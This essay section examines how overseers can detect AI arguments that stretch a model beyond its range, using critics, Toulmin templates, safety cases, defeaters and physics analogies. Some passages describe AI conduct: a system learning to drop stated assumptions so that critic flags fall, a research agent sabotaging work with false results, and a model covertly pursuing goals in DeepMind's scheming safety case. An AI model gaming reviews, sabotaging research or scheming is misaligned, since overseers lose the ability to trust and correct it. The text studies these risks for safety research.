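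The system can avoid penalties without overextending models any less. If the critic flagged 30% of the sound arguments that state their idealizations and 10% of those that don't, the system would learn not to state them. Flags would become rarer, which would look like improvement to the developer, but overseers would lose the information they need to check whether the model applies. The system might also learn to avoid models altogether, even where they work well.

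Nobody seems to have tested whether critics can find overextension and rank it correctly. The nearest evidence comes from moral argument. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a small language model to argue well, using 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight competing arguments, compared every pair in both orders, and was rewarded for the arguments it preferred.

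Before training, the model was a reasonable judge of quality. When it preferred the same argument in both orders, it agreed with human readers 78.5% of the time, and 93% when the readers had a strong preference. Training made it more decisive. On ambiguous moral choices, it changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases when the options were swapped, down from 14.3%. But its moral judgement did not improve. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, accepted the user's framing of a question more often (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%), and identified the moral of a fable less often (53.4%, down from 56.5%).

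The change in style is the most relevant result for overextension. The model used "must" and "should" more, and it made less use of "because", "though" and "even if", which attach reasons and exceptions to a conclusion. The reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature the researchers measured, so the model had learned to prefer arguments that sounded like verdicts. It also used "may" and "might" more, so it still expressed uncertainty.

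This model judged its own work without a separate critic, and it was much smaller than the systems people use for research. An opposing critic can do better, at least in mathematics, where Kenton and colleagues found that such a critic kept the judge from being fooled during training.

Another option is to reward an author for each correct step. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Hunter Lightman and others used 800,000 human judgements of individual steps to improve a system's mathematics. The system solved 78% of a set of competition problems, substantially more than when only the final answer was rewarded. In mathematics, a bad argument normally contains a bad step. In the prisoner's dilemma argument, the author would earn a reward for each of lines 1 to 5, and the outcome would depend on whether the person judging line 6 noticed what was missing.

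## Argument formats that force the applicability claim into the open

An author can leave a premise out of an essay without the omission being obvious. A form with a space for that premise makes the omission easier to see, because the author has to fill it in or leave it blank. Philosophers, engineers and regulators have designed several such forms, which differ in where the author has to state that the model fits the case.

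### Where each format puts the claim

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin introduced an influential scheme in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). His example is an argument that a man called Harry is a British subject.

| Part | Toulmin's example | The prisoner's dilemma argument |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds: the facts offered | Harry was born in Bermuda | In the game, each player does better by defecting |
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | Rational agents do not cooperate |
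| Warrant: the rule that connects them | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | Rational agents are generally in the position of players in the game |
| Backing: the support for the warrant | The nationality laws | Evidence that such agents meet only once |
| Qualifier: how firmly the claim holds | Presumably | Presumably |
| Rebuttal: the exceptions | Unless both his parents were foreign | Unless they may meet again |

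The applicability claim is what Toulmin called the warrant. He observed that people usually state their grounds and leave the warrant implicit, as in line 6. That warrant is hard to believe once it is written down, and an author who looks for backing will find little.

*TRACE* (2026), a method for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, uses Toulmin's scheme to determine what to extract from an argument. It draws on a 2008 catalogue by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno for the questions to ask about what it extracts. The catalogue covers some sixty common patterns of argument, each with critical questions about the points where it tends to fail.

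Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, give an example of an argument from analogy in which someone who went without sunscreen yesterday and came to no harm concludes that a friend can do without it today. The critical questions are whether the weather, the time outdoors and the friend's skin are similar, and whether sunscreen has ever been needed on a day like this one.

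Using a model is much like arguing from analogy, so an evaluator can ask the questions that apply to analogies. For two fishing crews, those are whether the crews will meet only once, as the model's players do, and whether a similar group has ever managed to cooperate. Alanya's fishers are one such group. Because the questions come with the pattern of argument, they can reveal an assumption that the author never noticed. But someone has to choose the right pattern first. If an evaluator treats line 6 as a deduction from the definition of rationality, nobody will ask whether the crews are similar to the players.

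An argument map is a diagram in which boxes contain claims and arrows show which claims support or attack others. One debate in DebateLab@KIT's *syncIALO*, a collection of maps generated by language models, has 511 claims joined by 510 arrows. In a map of this kind, the applicability claim is implicit in the arrow from line 5 to line 6 rather than written in a box. Because critics can attack only claims, someone has to write it out as a premise before anyone can object to it.

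A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for thinking that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers often draw one in goal structuring notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. It has boxes for goals (the claims), strategies (how the author argues for a goal) and solutions (the evidence), with side entries for context, assumptions and justifications. An argument about the fishing crews might contain these entries:

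- Goal: The two crews will not limit their catch unless a government makes them.
- Context: Two named crews share one bay for the next ten seasons.
- Strategy: Treat each season as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.
- Assumption: What a crew does this season has no effect on what the other does next season.
- Justification: Why a single round is a suitable model.
- Solution: The payoff table and lines 1 to 5.

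The applicability claim is divided between the assumption and the justification. The assumption looks doubtful next to "the next ten seasons".

Engineers also attach defeaters to a safety case, which are specific doubts about it. *CoDefeater* notes that they have added defeaters to goal structuring notation as well as to other notations. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

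- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as a record of these crews limiting their catch.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a mistake in estimating the payoffs.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the premises could be true and the conclusion false, such as the fact that the crews meet every season.

A critic of an overextended argument needs an undercutting defeater, which is an objection to the link between the evidence and the conclusion, because the evidence may be good and nobody may know yet whether the conclusion is false.

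### A safety case that lists its assumptions

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It considers the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four main claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well; an agent that plays well makes few mistakes; the error rate stays low while the company uses the agent; and errors that rare cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

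Near the beginning, they list three assumptions that the argument needs:

- Developers can show that the agent did not avoid trying strategies that training would have rewarded.
- The debate rules prevent obfuscated arguments, which in their chosen protocol also requires the arguments to be stable.
- Human judgements are reliable enough on the questions that people have to decide.

Buhl and colleagues also state that their argument applies only in settings where a few bad decisions can do little damage, and they explain that its last two main claims fail elsewhere. They left two evidence boxes blank because they had no good evidence for them. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, so even someone who reads only the conclusion will not mistake the sketch for a finding that such an agent is safe.

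In the diagram notation called claims, arguments, evidence, an author who replaces a claim with one that is easier to support has to add a side-claim explaining why the easier claim captures what matters in the original. Replacing "these crews will not cooperate" with "players in the game will not cooperate" is such a substitution, so the applicability claim would get its own box in the diagram.

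An author who splits a claim into several parts also has to add a side-claim, unless the parts logically imply the whole. Buhl and colleagues sometimes use this exemption when the parts would imply the whole only after some rephrasing. That is reasonable in a sketch, but someone could use the same exemption to present lines 1 to 5 of the prisoner's dilemma argument as a proof of line 6.

One defeater in the sketch is that a debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims, making an invalid argument look valid. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this. An author could use "rational agents" to mean players who meet once, then use it in another subclaim to mean everybody.

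### Fields that require a stated range of use

Toxicologists often predict how poisonous a chemical is from its structure, using statistical models fitted to chemicals that laboratories have tested. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for models that regulators might rely on, the third of which is that a model should have a defined domain of applicability. Under the European Union's chemicals law, a company can submit a prediction in place of a test only if the substance falls within that domain. The company must document this, and the European Chemicals Agency checks a share of the submissions.

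One common method measures how far a new chemical lies from the ones used to build the model. Suppose that a model predicts toxicity to fish from one property, how readily a chemical dissolves in fat, and that its builders used 50 chemicals. On a logarithmic scale, their values have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The "leverage" of a new chemical with the value x is

h = 1/50 + (x − 3)²/50.

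By a common rule of thumb, a chemical is outside the domain if its leverage, h, is more than three times the number of fitted constants divided by the number of chemicals, which here is 3 × 2/50 = 0.12. A chemical with the value 5 has a leverage of 0.10 and passes, while one with the value 6 has a leverage of 0.20 and fails.

A chemical with the value 3 passes easily, but the model could still be badly wrong about it if the chemical poisons fish by a different mechanism, such as reacting with their proteins. OECD guidance therefore says a domain can also include limits on structure and mechanism. The same problem would arise with fishing crews whose payoffs match the table exactly but who meet every season.

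Engineers who use computer models as evidence about medical devices start from a "context of use", which states the model's role and scope in answering a particular question. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers built a 2018 standard around this idea, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended a similar approach in 2023. Suppose a manufacturer uses a model to find which of five sizes of hip implant is weakest, and then tests that size in a laboratory. If the model were to replace that test, it would have a different context of use, even with the same equations. The manufacturer would also need stronger evidence for the model, because the evidence the standard requires depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The engineers have to assess how relevant their validation tests are to the context of use, and FDA reviewers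 examine that assessment when the manufacturer applies to sell the device.

Banks use models to set prices and estimate losses. In guidance issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency warned that even a sound model carries a high risk if a bank misapplies it. They expected banks to document each model's assumptions and limitations and to have the model validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in the result. They called this "effective challenge" and said the challengers needed the right incentives and enough competence and influence to get changes made. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority adopted similar principles, which took effect in May 2024. Supervisors mostly check that a bank has such a process and leave the validation of individual models to the bank.

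In all three fields, someone other than the author is supposed to check the stated range. An AI system that fills in a template for its own argument has no such check unless the overseer arranges one.

### A completed template

Suppose an author must complete a template before concluding that rational agents cannot cooperate. The target is any two rational agents who could both gain by cooperating. The template's status column uses Musgrave's distinction between assumptions that limit a theory's domain and those that are supposed to make no difference.

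| Assumption | Status | Where the result holds | What happens outside that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payoffs are in the order 5, 3, 1, 0 | Domain | Any payoffs in that order | If mutual cooperation pays more than defecting on a cooperator, the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate |
| Players care only about their own payoffs | Domain | Each player gives the other's payoff less than 1/4 of the weight of their own | Above 2/3, cooperating is better whatever the other does |
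| The players meet once | Treated as making no difference, but it does | A single round | With no known last round, steady cooperation is possible when d is at least 0.5 |
| The players cannot change the rules | Treated as making no difference, but it does | The penalty for defecting is less than 1 | With a penalty above 2, cooperating is better whatever the other does |
| Each player's choice is independent of the other's | Domain | Players who reason separately | For two copies of one computer program, philosophers disagree about which choice is rational |

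The figures in the second row come from adding a fraction w of the other player's payoff to one's own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better when w is above 1/4. When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, the best choice is the opposite of the other player's.

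The strongest conclusion that remains is that if two agents care only about their own payoffs, will never meet again, cannot change the rules and choose independently, it is rational for each to defect, although both would do better if both cooperated. The model supports no conclusion about whether rational agents who don't meet these conditions can cooperate.

An overseer can check the third row just by asking whether the agents in question will meet again. The author has a harder job, because the single-round game contains no repetition or penalties, so filling in the last column for those rows requires other models.

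### Evidence on whether formats help

#### Argument maps

Much of the research on argument maps comes from classrooms. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) followed undergraduates who spent 12 weeks mapping arguments from philosophy papers. They improved substantially more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed from the start, and the students also received individual feedback every week. According to Fairleigh Dickinson University, a 2026 meta-analysis of 14 studies found that such tools can improve learning. *Charting the field*, a 2025 review, reports that validation is scarce. The students in the 2018 study drew maps themselves for 12 weeks, so their gains may not carry over to people who read a map drawn by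 an AI system.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, studied a situation closer to the overseer's. They had 204 people answer 15 puzzles, read an AI system's reasoning about each one, and answer again. Some saw the reasoning as an argument map, and others saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points. For five of the puzzles, the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

On hard verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from clues, people with maps followed the wrong reasoning about 20 percentage points less often and corrected it about 18 points more often. The maps made no difference on easy verbal puzzles. On visual puzzles, people with maps corrected wrong answers 23 points less often, perhaps because a diagram of claims does not help in checking a pattern of shapes.

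The verbal result is encouraging because some of the faulty reasoning left out a constraint that the answer depended on. But the puzzle was on the screen, so people could compare the map with the full list of clues, while an overseer reading about fishing crews has no such list. The maps also shortened most statements to a few words, and readers had to hover over a box to see the rest. If the software shortened "players who meet once both defect" to "players defect", the map would hide the most important condition.

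*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that an interactive diagram helped people find faulty steps in an AI system's reasoning. The diagram came with an automatic error detector, so the layout may not be the only reason people did better.

AI systems can write in these formats without losing much accuracy. In *Glassbox*, Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026) had two language models answer three sets of questions, both with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with reasoning laid out in Toulmin's scheme. Toulmin's scheme changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in five of the six comparisons and lowered it from 84.6% to 79.9% in the other. Unfortunately, their version of the scheme omits the qualifier, which could help expose overextension.

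#### Critical questions

Calvo Figueras and Agerri had 11 language models write critical questions about contributions to political and online debates. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments. Only about 57% of the best model's questions were useful. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scoring method probably missed some useful questions.

Half the questions from two of the models followed one of two templates, one of which asked what evidence a speaker had given for a claim. Whoever wrote line 6 could answer that question by pointing to lines 1 to 5. Language models were also poor at judging whether questions were useful. Without human-labelled examples for comparison, they agreed with people barely more than would be expected by chance. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, the winning entry in a competition on the same task, separated writing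 questions from selecting the best three.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested how well AI systems answer such questions. Nine systems gave verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas. Another system then identified the pattern of each argument and asked Walton's questions for it. The nine systems generally defended themselves well. When they failed, they mostly gave too little reason for the conclusion, as line 6 does. This can happen even when every premise is acceptable and relevant.

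Weak defences also tended to contain more hedging, so an overseer can't take a few uses of "may" or "perhaps" as a sign that the author has dealt with a problem. Each system whose reasoning could be compared with its published justification used a different pattern of argument in each in at least 20% of dilemmas. Questions about the justification can therefore miss an assumption in the reasoning.

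#### AI-assisted searches for defeaters

Engineers have also used language models to search safety cases for defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls these searches promising but limited in coverage and still dependent on human judgement.

Human judgement may not be reliable either. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examined two experts' ratings of 171 AI-written defeaters about a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from damage. The experts rated how specifically each defeater said what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, they agreed in 42 of 75 cases (56%), and chance alone would have produced about 57%. Both experts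 gave most reasons the top mark, so their overall opinions were closer than this suggests. But they didn't agree on which reasons were weak, which is what an overseer would need to know.

Rohlinger and colleagues mention a criticism that this kind of work has come to use "defeater" for hazards, which are different from flaws in an argument. For example, "the radar might fail" describes a hazard, while "the radar tests took place only on dry roads" is a reason to doubt that the results apply in the rain. A search for defeaters that finds only hazards will miss overextension.

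#### Output formats

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested a task close to filling in a template. Language models were given a conclusion from an encyclopedia article on ethics and had to recover the premises. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1, with deductions for missing and superfluous premises. When they told the models exactly how many premises the argument had, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.510 to 0.662, and three other models improved by similar amounts. With one fixed set of instructions for all five models, the average score over all questions, including ones that asked for the conclusion, rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

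Some of the apparent failures thus happened because the models guessed wrong about the form of answer the researchers wanted. This gives templates mild support. However, anyone who can tell an AI model that an argument has exactly three premises already knows the argument, and nobody knows in advance how many assumptions a model of a fishery makes. The wrong format can also lower scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell to 0.200 when the researchers asked for only the single most likely conclusion. The scores are rough because they depend on one annotator's reference answers and on an AI judge that agreed only moderately with a person.

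#### Checking one entry at a time

A template also divides an argument into entries that a person can check separately. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) shows mathematically when a series of small checks justifies accepting a claim. Suppose a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing each check, however cleverly the AI system answers, and the reviewer makes a mistake in 2% of checks. A false claim then passes all five of five checks at most 0.52⁵, or about 4%, of the time. If the AI system answers every question adequately, a true claim passes all five at least 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of the time. Adding checks lets through fewer false claims but also rejects more true ones.

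The theorem covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and someone has to supply the percentages. The paper's example is a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The reviewer picks one of the schedule's requirements at random, so if the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict.

The claim "This game is a good enough model of the fishery" is not definitely true or false until someone says what counts as good enough. A template can help by replacing it with narrower claims, such as "the crews will not meet next season". But nobody can say how likely a given question is to expose a false applicability claim, so the guarantee doesn't extend to that claim. In the paper's simulations, which used AI systems in both roles, answers that the reviewing system accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only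 some pairs of systems.

Checking entries separately also has a drawback. The same paper describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their combined verdicts were unreliable. In the safety case for the fishing crews, a reviewer who saw only the assumption, without the ten seasons in the context entry, would have less reason to doubt it.

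### Unnoticed assumptions, rote answers and undeserved trust

People can't list assumptions they haven't noticed. Before 2007, an economist could have carefully filled in a template for a model of the economy without mentioning that the model had no banks.

Questions drawn from other people's past mistakes are a partial answer. In a 2026 paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers compared the argument with what other safety-critical industries expect of a safety case. They found that it did not define "severe harm" or say how long the conclusion would remain valid. It also left unclear whether "AI model" included tools and long-term memory, and whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or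 all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A reader could raise any of these points without special knowledge of Gemini.

The reviewers also judged the results to be moderate evidence that the system lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence for DeepMind's conclusion that the system would lack such stealth in real use.

Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, and some of the missing material may exist but be unpublished. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it only as research. Still, DeepMind's argument had a clear structure and listed some of its own defeaters, but the format alone did not expose the other gaps. Outsiders with a list of questions found them after about four months of work in total.

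A list of questions covers only the kinds of omission someone has already encountered. Another safeguard is to limit the verdict to cases similar to those the author has evidence about, as toxicologists do. An unnoticed factor is then less likely to mislead a reader, because the verdict covers fewer cases where that factor might matter. The problem remains, though, because someone still has to decide which similarities count.

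People also fill in boxes by rote. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but in 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An AI system can produce rote entries very quickly. "The model assumes rational agents, and results may differ in practice" fits almost any model in game theory, so it doesn't help the overseer judge whether a particular model applies.

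An overseer can discourage this by accepting only entries that could turn out to be false in the case at hand, such as "the crews will not meet again". It also helps to have the entries checked by someone who gains from finding a gap, such as an opponent in a debate. But pressure to justify applicability can go too far. In the MisleadQA tests, systems told to use only applicable passages often stopped giving answers they had previously got right.

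Finally, a tidy layout may make an argument look as though someone has checked it. The experiment by Wang, Ma and colleagues counts against this as a general rule, since maps made people less likely to follow wrong reasoning on hard verbal puzzles. But people were less satisfied with maps on the verbal puzzles, where maps helped, and more satisfied with them on the visual puzzles, where maps did harm. So asking overseers which format they find most helpful is a poor way to choose one.

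A better test would be to plant overextensions in some arguments, give reviewers the arguments with and without a template, and count how often they accept the verdict. Researchers would also need to count how often they accept the verdicts of the sound arguments, because the template might only make reviewers more suspicious of everything. Nowak and colleagues plan to study whether their maps help people detect planted errors, but they do not mention overextension.

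## Whether an overseer can know a model's limits without a better model

The template for the prisoner's dilemma could show where the single-round game stops applying because game theorists already have a better model, the repeated game. An overseer will often lack a better model, perhaps because nobody has one or because an AI system has one that people can't follow. Critics, debates and templates then help only if people can find the limits of a model they can't yet replace.

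### The exchange between Irving and Dai

Geoffrey Irving and Wei Dai argued about this in 2025 in the comments on the debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues. Irving co-wrote the original debate proposal and works at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Dai is a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and decision theory. Dai worried that debate would confront human judges with questions unlike any they had considered. People handle such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow.

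Irving suggested formalizing parts of a subject so that less would depend on human judgement. Dai answered that nobody can quickly become confident that a formalization of a philosophical problem is right, and that promising ones had turned out to be flawed. His examples were decision theory and Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis. Irving replied that both still give useful results within some range, as Newtonian physics does, and made roughly this argument:

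1. People have a theory, A, that works within a limited range.
2. A better theory, B, works over a wider range. The AI systems know B, but people can't get at it even with the help of debate.
3. People do know how far they have tested A, for example at what energies and over what distances.
4. Debaters can explain those limits to a judge more easily than they can explain B. So a debater can argue that A doesn't resolve a question because the answer depends on using A too far outside its tested range.

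The judge can then accept "A does not resolve this" without understanding B. In an argument about fishing crews, a debater would only need to refute the claim that the model applies, without supplying the right theory of fisheries. The drawback is what Irving calls a capability cap, since the AI systems know B but nobody can use it. Irving concedes that the plan fails if success requires B, for instance because B gives one side an advantage in a contest between AI systems.

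Dai objected that people can see that a philosophical theory is wrong about some questions but can't formally characterize the domain in which it is right. He added that people also adopt wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them, and that an AI system that had to answer every physics question with Newtonian mechanics would do disastrously, especially against adversaries. He had already asked how competitive Irving's team meant debate to be, because a rival would not have to accept the same cap.

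*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) gives some support to the point about slow correction, observing that professional philosophers have produced more and more work without converging on the big questions. But open disagreement is less of a problem for Irving's plan than agreement on a wrong answer, because an overseer can see that a question is unresolved when experts are still arguing about it.

Irving and Dai both think that existing philosophical theories fail somewhere and accept that a cautious user could lose to a rival, though Irving gives this a lower probability than Dai does, "but not that low". They mainly disagree about step 3. Irving thinks philosophy is in much the same position as physics before relativity, with known cases where the older theories fail and several candidates to replace them. Dai thinks decision theory is far more confusing than that. Physics is a good test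 of step 3 because physicists now know the successor theories and can check what people could have worked out without them.

### What Newtonian mechanics revealed before relativity

Astronomers had evidence of a limit to Newton's theory of gravity for half a century before they had a better theory. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this movement, but in 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported a small remainder, which Simon Newcomb later put at 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein explained the remainder with general relativity in 1915.

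*When effective theories predict* (Wells, 2011) recounts that nearly everyone blamed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit on unseen matter, such as a small planet called Vulcan, rather than on Newton's law. This was a sensible guess, since the same reasoning about Uranus had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Newcomb, the leading expert, still preferred unseen matter in work that appeared in 1910. There had also been a false alarm in 1745, when Alexis Clairaut proposed changing Newton's law to fit the Moon's orbit, then found that there was no discrepancy to explain.

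An anomaly therefore doesn't show whether the theory, the data or the description of the case is wrong. For Irving's purpose, an overseer may not need to know which. An overseer in 1880 could have refused to rely on Newton's theory and the known planets for Mercury's exact position, whatever the cause of the error.

It is harder to know in advance which cases count as untested. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell applied classical mechanics to the molecules of air and got about 1.33 for the ratio of its two heat capacities, where experiments gave about 1.41. Physicists needed quantum mechanics to explain the difference. Air at room temperature was not extreme by any measure Maxwell's contemporaries would have thought to use, and they could not have foreseen the problem from a list of the speeds and distances at which classical mechanics had been tested.

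Wells argues that people could have anticipated Mercury's anomaly before anyone measured it. Nothing in the symmetries of Newtonian physics requires gravity to follow an exact inverse-square law. Someone who took the law as an approximation would have written the potential between the Sun (mass M) and a planet (mass m) at distance r as

V(r) = (GMm/r)(1 + R/r + …),

where G is Newton's constant and R is an unknown length. The extra term is tiny when r is much larger than R, which is why the simple law works so well. It also makes the perihelion advance by 2πR/ρ radians on each orbit, where ρ is a length close to the size of the orbit. Mercury's 43 arcseconds require R to be 4.4 km. The same R gives 8.6 arcseconds per century for Venus and 3.8 for the Earth, and the measured values are 8.4 ± 4.8 and 5.0 ± 1.2. So without relativity one could have found not only a limit but a workable correction.

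Wells also thinks people could have guessed the rough size of R. The obvious length to make from the Sun's mass and the speed of light c is GM/c², about 1.5 km, which gives 14 arcseconds per century for Mercury, too low by only a factor of three. But this guess seems to rely partly on hindsight, because it depends on choosing the speed of light. Pierre-Simon Laplace thought that some observations implied a speed for gravity eight million times greater. With his figure, R shrinks by a factor of about 64 trillion and nobody could ever have detected the effect.

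### Theories that estimate their own error

Physicists now often build the expectation of failure into a theory. An effective theory covers a limited range, usually low energies, and uses a series of correction terms to account for whatever happens beyond it. Rivat (2020) argues in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations* that "intrinsic empirical limitations" best characterize such theories. According to *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023), an effective theory is also largely safe from later revision within its range, because its results there hardly depend on the unknown physics at higher energies.

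Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, shows how a theory can yield its own limit. Willenbrock, in *Higgs Physics*, a 1996 lecture, gives the calculation. At energy E, the first term of the series is proportional to G_F·E², where G_F is a measured constant, and the next is proportional to the square of that. Quantum mechanics sets a maximum for how strongly two particles can scatter, because probabilities can't exceed 1. The first term reaches this maximum at

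E = √(√2·π/G_F) ≈ 600 GeV

(A GeV is a billion electronvolts.) Around that energy, every term matters as much as the first, and the theory no longer predicts anything. One can work this out without the successor theory.

The real limit was much lower. A particle called the W boson carries the weak force, and Fermi's theory becomes inaccurate as collision energies approach the W's mass, about 80 GeV. The error is roughly (E/80)², or 1% at 8 GeV. Someone who knew only the 600 GeV figure might have estimated it as (8/600)², or about 0.02%. The calculation gives only an upper bound on the energy at which the theory fails. The gap between that bound and the real limit is large here because the weak force is weak. For pions, which interact strongly, the corresponding theory has an estimated limit of 0.45 GeV, and new particles do begin to appear at about that energy.

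Willenbrock made two forecasts of this kind for the theory that replaced Fermi's. The first was that without a Higgs boson, which nobody had yet observed, the theory would stop yielding predictions at about 1,200 GeV. Physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, at 125 GeV. The second was that something new would replace the standard Higgs model by about 3,000 GeV, since otherwise two large quantities would have to cancel almost exactly, which Willenbrock considered unnatural. By 2025 the Large Hadron Collider had found no sign of a replacement. The first forecast relied on a contradiction inside the theory, while the second, like Wells's guess about R, relied on a sense of what nature is likely to do.

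The terms of a theory's series also provide evidence about the theory's limits. If successive terms are 1, 0.3 and 0.09, the next is probably about 0.03, and the theory will fail at about 3.3 times the present energy. In *Bayesian truncation errors in chiral effective field theory*, Melendez, Wesolowski and Furnstahl (2017) use this reasoning to derive probability distributions for the error and for the energy at which the theory fails. They have to assume that the coefficients in the series are of ordinary size.

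*Inferring the breakdown scales of the chiral expansions for $g_A$ and $m_N$* (Ekström, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to two properties of protons and neutrons that physicists calculate as series in the pion's mass.

| Property | Pion mass at which the series breaks down | Approximate shrinkage per power of the real pion mass (139 MeV) | The same at 300 MeV |
|---|---|---|---|
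| Mass of the proton or neutron | about 490 MeV | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Axial coupling, which affects beta decay | about 230 MeV | 0.60 | 1.30 |

The last column matters because physicists often simulate pions heavier than real ones and use the series to extrapolate back. At 300 MeV, the first series still converges slowly and the second doesn't converge at all. So one theory can have quite different limits for two questions about the same particle. Ekström and colleagues think the lower limit arises because the series leaves out an excited state about 290 MeV above the proton.

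Philosophers have questioned how much such methods can establish. Physicists justify them partly by showing that many high-energy theories would look alike at low energies. *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018) argues that this only makes sceptical doubts "retreat a level". The worry, as *Challenges to Effective Realism* explains it, is that the set of theories physicists considered may not be comprehensive. Robustness analysis has the same weakness, because every version of a model can share a false assumption.

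Physics supports step 3, provided that some quantity, such as energy or distance, measures how near a case is to the theory's limit. Using such quantities, people have found limits from inside a theory, sometimes in advance, though the estimates can be several times too generous.

### Warning signs in decision theory and ethics

Decision theorists look for the limits of their theories in problem cases, as astronomers found a limit of Newton's theory in Mercury's orbit. In Newcomb's problem, you may take a closed box alone or together with a clear box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it causes. It recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and taking both is sure to yield $1,000 more. Evidential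 decision theory also treats the choice as evidence about what is in the closed box, and recommends taking only that box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000.

A defender of causal decision theory can accept these figures and still deny that there is anything to explain, whereas nobody could do the same with the measurements of Mercury. As *On Functional Decision Theory* explains, decision theorists have traditionally held that irrationality is sometimes an advantage. Its first example is a man who is open to blackmail. He would be better off paying than being exposed, so blackmailing him is worthwhile, but nobody would try if he were known to be irrational enough to refuse. On this view, the winnings of people who take one box don't refute causal decision theory any more than the irrational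 man's good fortune does.

Conflicts within a theory are harder to dismiss, as they were with Fermi's theory. Before the predictor acts, causal decision theory recommends paying up to $979,000 to bind yourself to take one box. Afterwards, it recommends taking both. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a related puzzle. One argument for taking both boxes is that you should never choose an act that you know leaves you worse off than an alternative you can identify. Whatever supports this principle for single choices also seems to support it for sequences of choices, where causal decision theory appears to violate it.

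Ethical theories can show similar signs of their limits. In an infinite universe, a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare gets an infinite total whether or not they save a particular life, so the total can't rank the two acts. Anyone can see that limit without a better theory. Other cases depend on intuition. Most people think a surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to save five others with that patient's organs, but a utilitarian can reply that the intuition is mistaken.

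What ethics lacks is the physicist's ratio. Nobody can calculate that a tax proposal is 2% of the way to the surgeon's case. Decision theory comes closer. If the predictor is right with probability p, evidential decision theory recommends one box when

1,000,000p > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p),

which means p > 0.5005. So the two theories disagree as soon as the predictor does very slightly better than a coin. They agree when a choice is connected to what matters only through its effects, as when someone decides whether to repair a boat's engine. An overseer could accept a verdict where the rival theories agree and answer "not resolved" where they don't.

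This partly answers Dai, because it marks out a domain without using a successor theory. But the theories could agree and all be wrong. The domain also excludes interactions between copies of one AI system, where each copy's choice is evidence about the other's.

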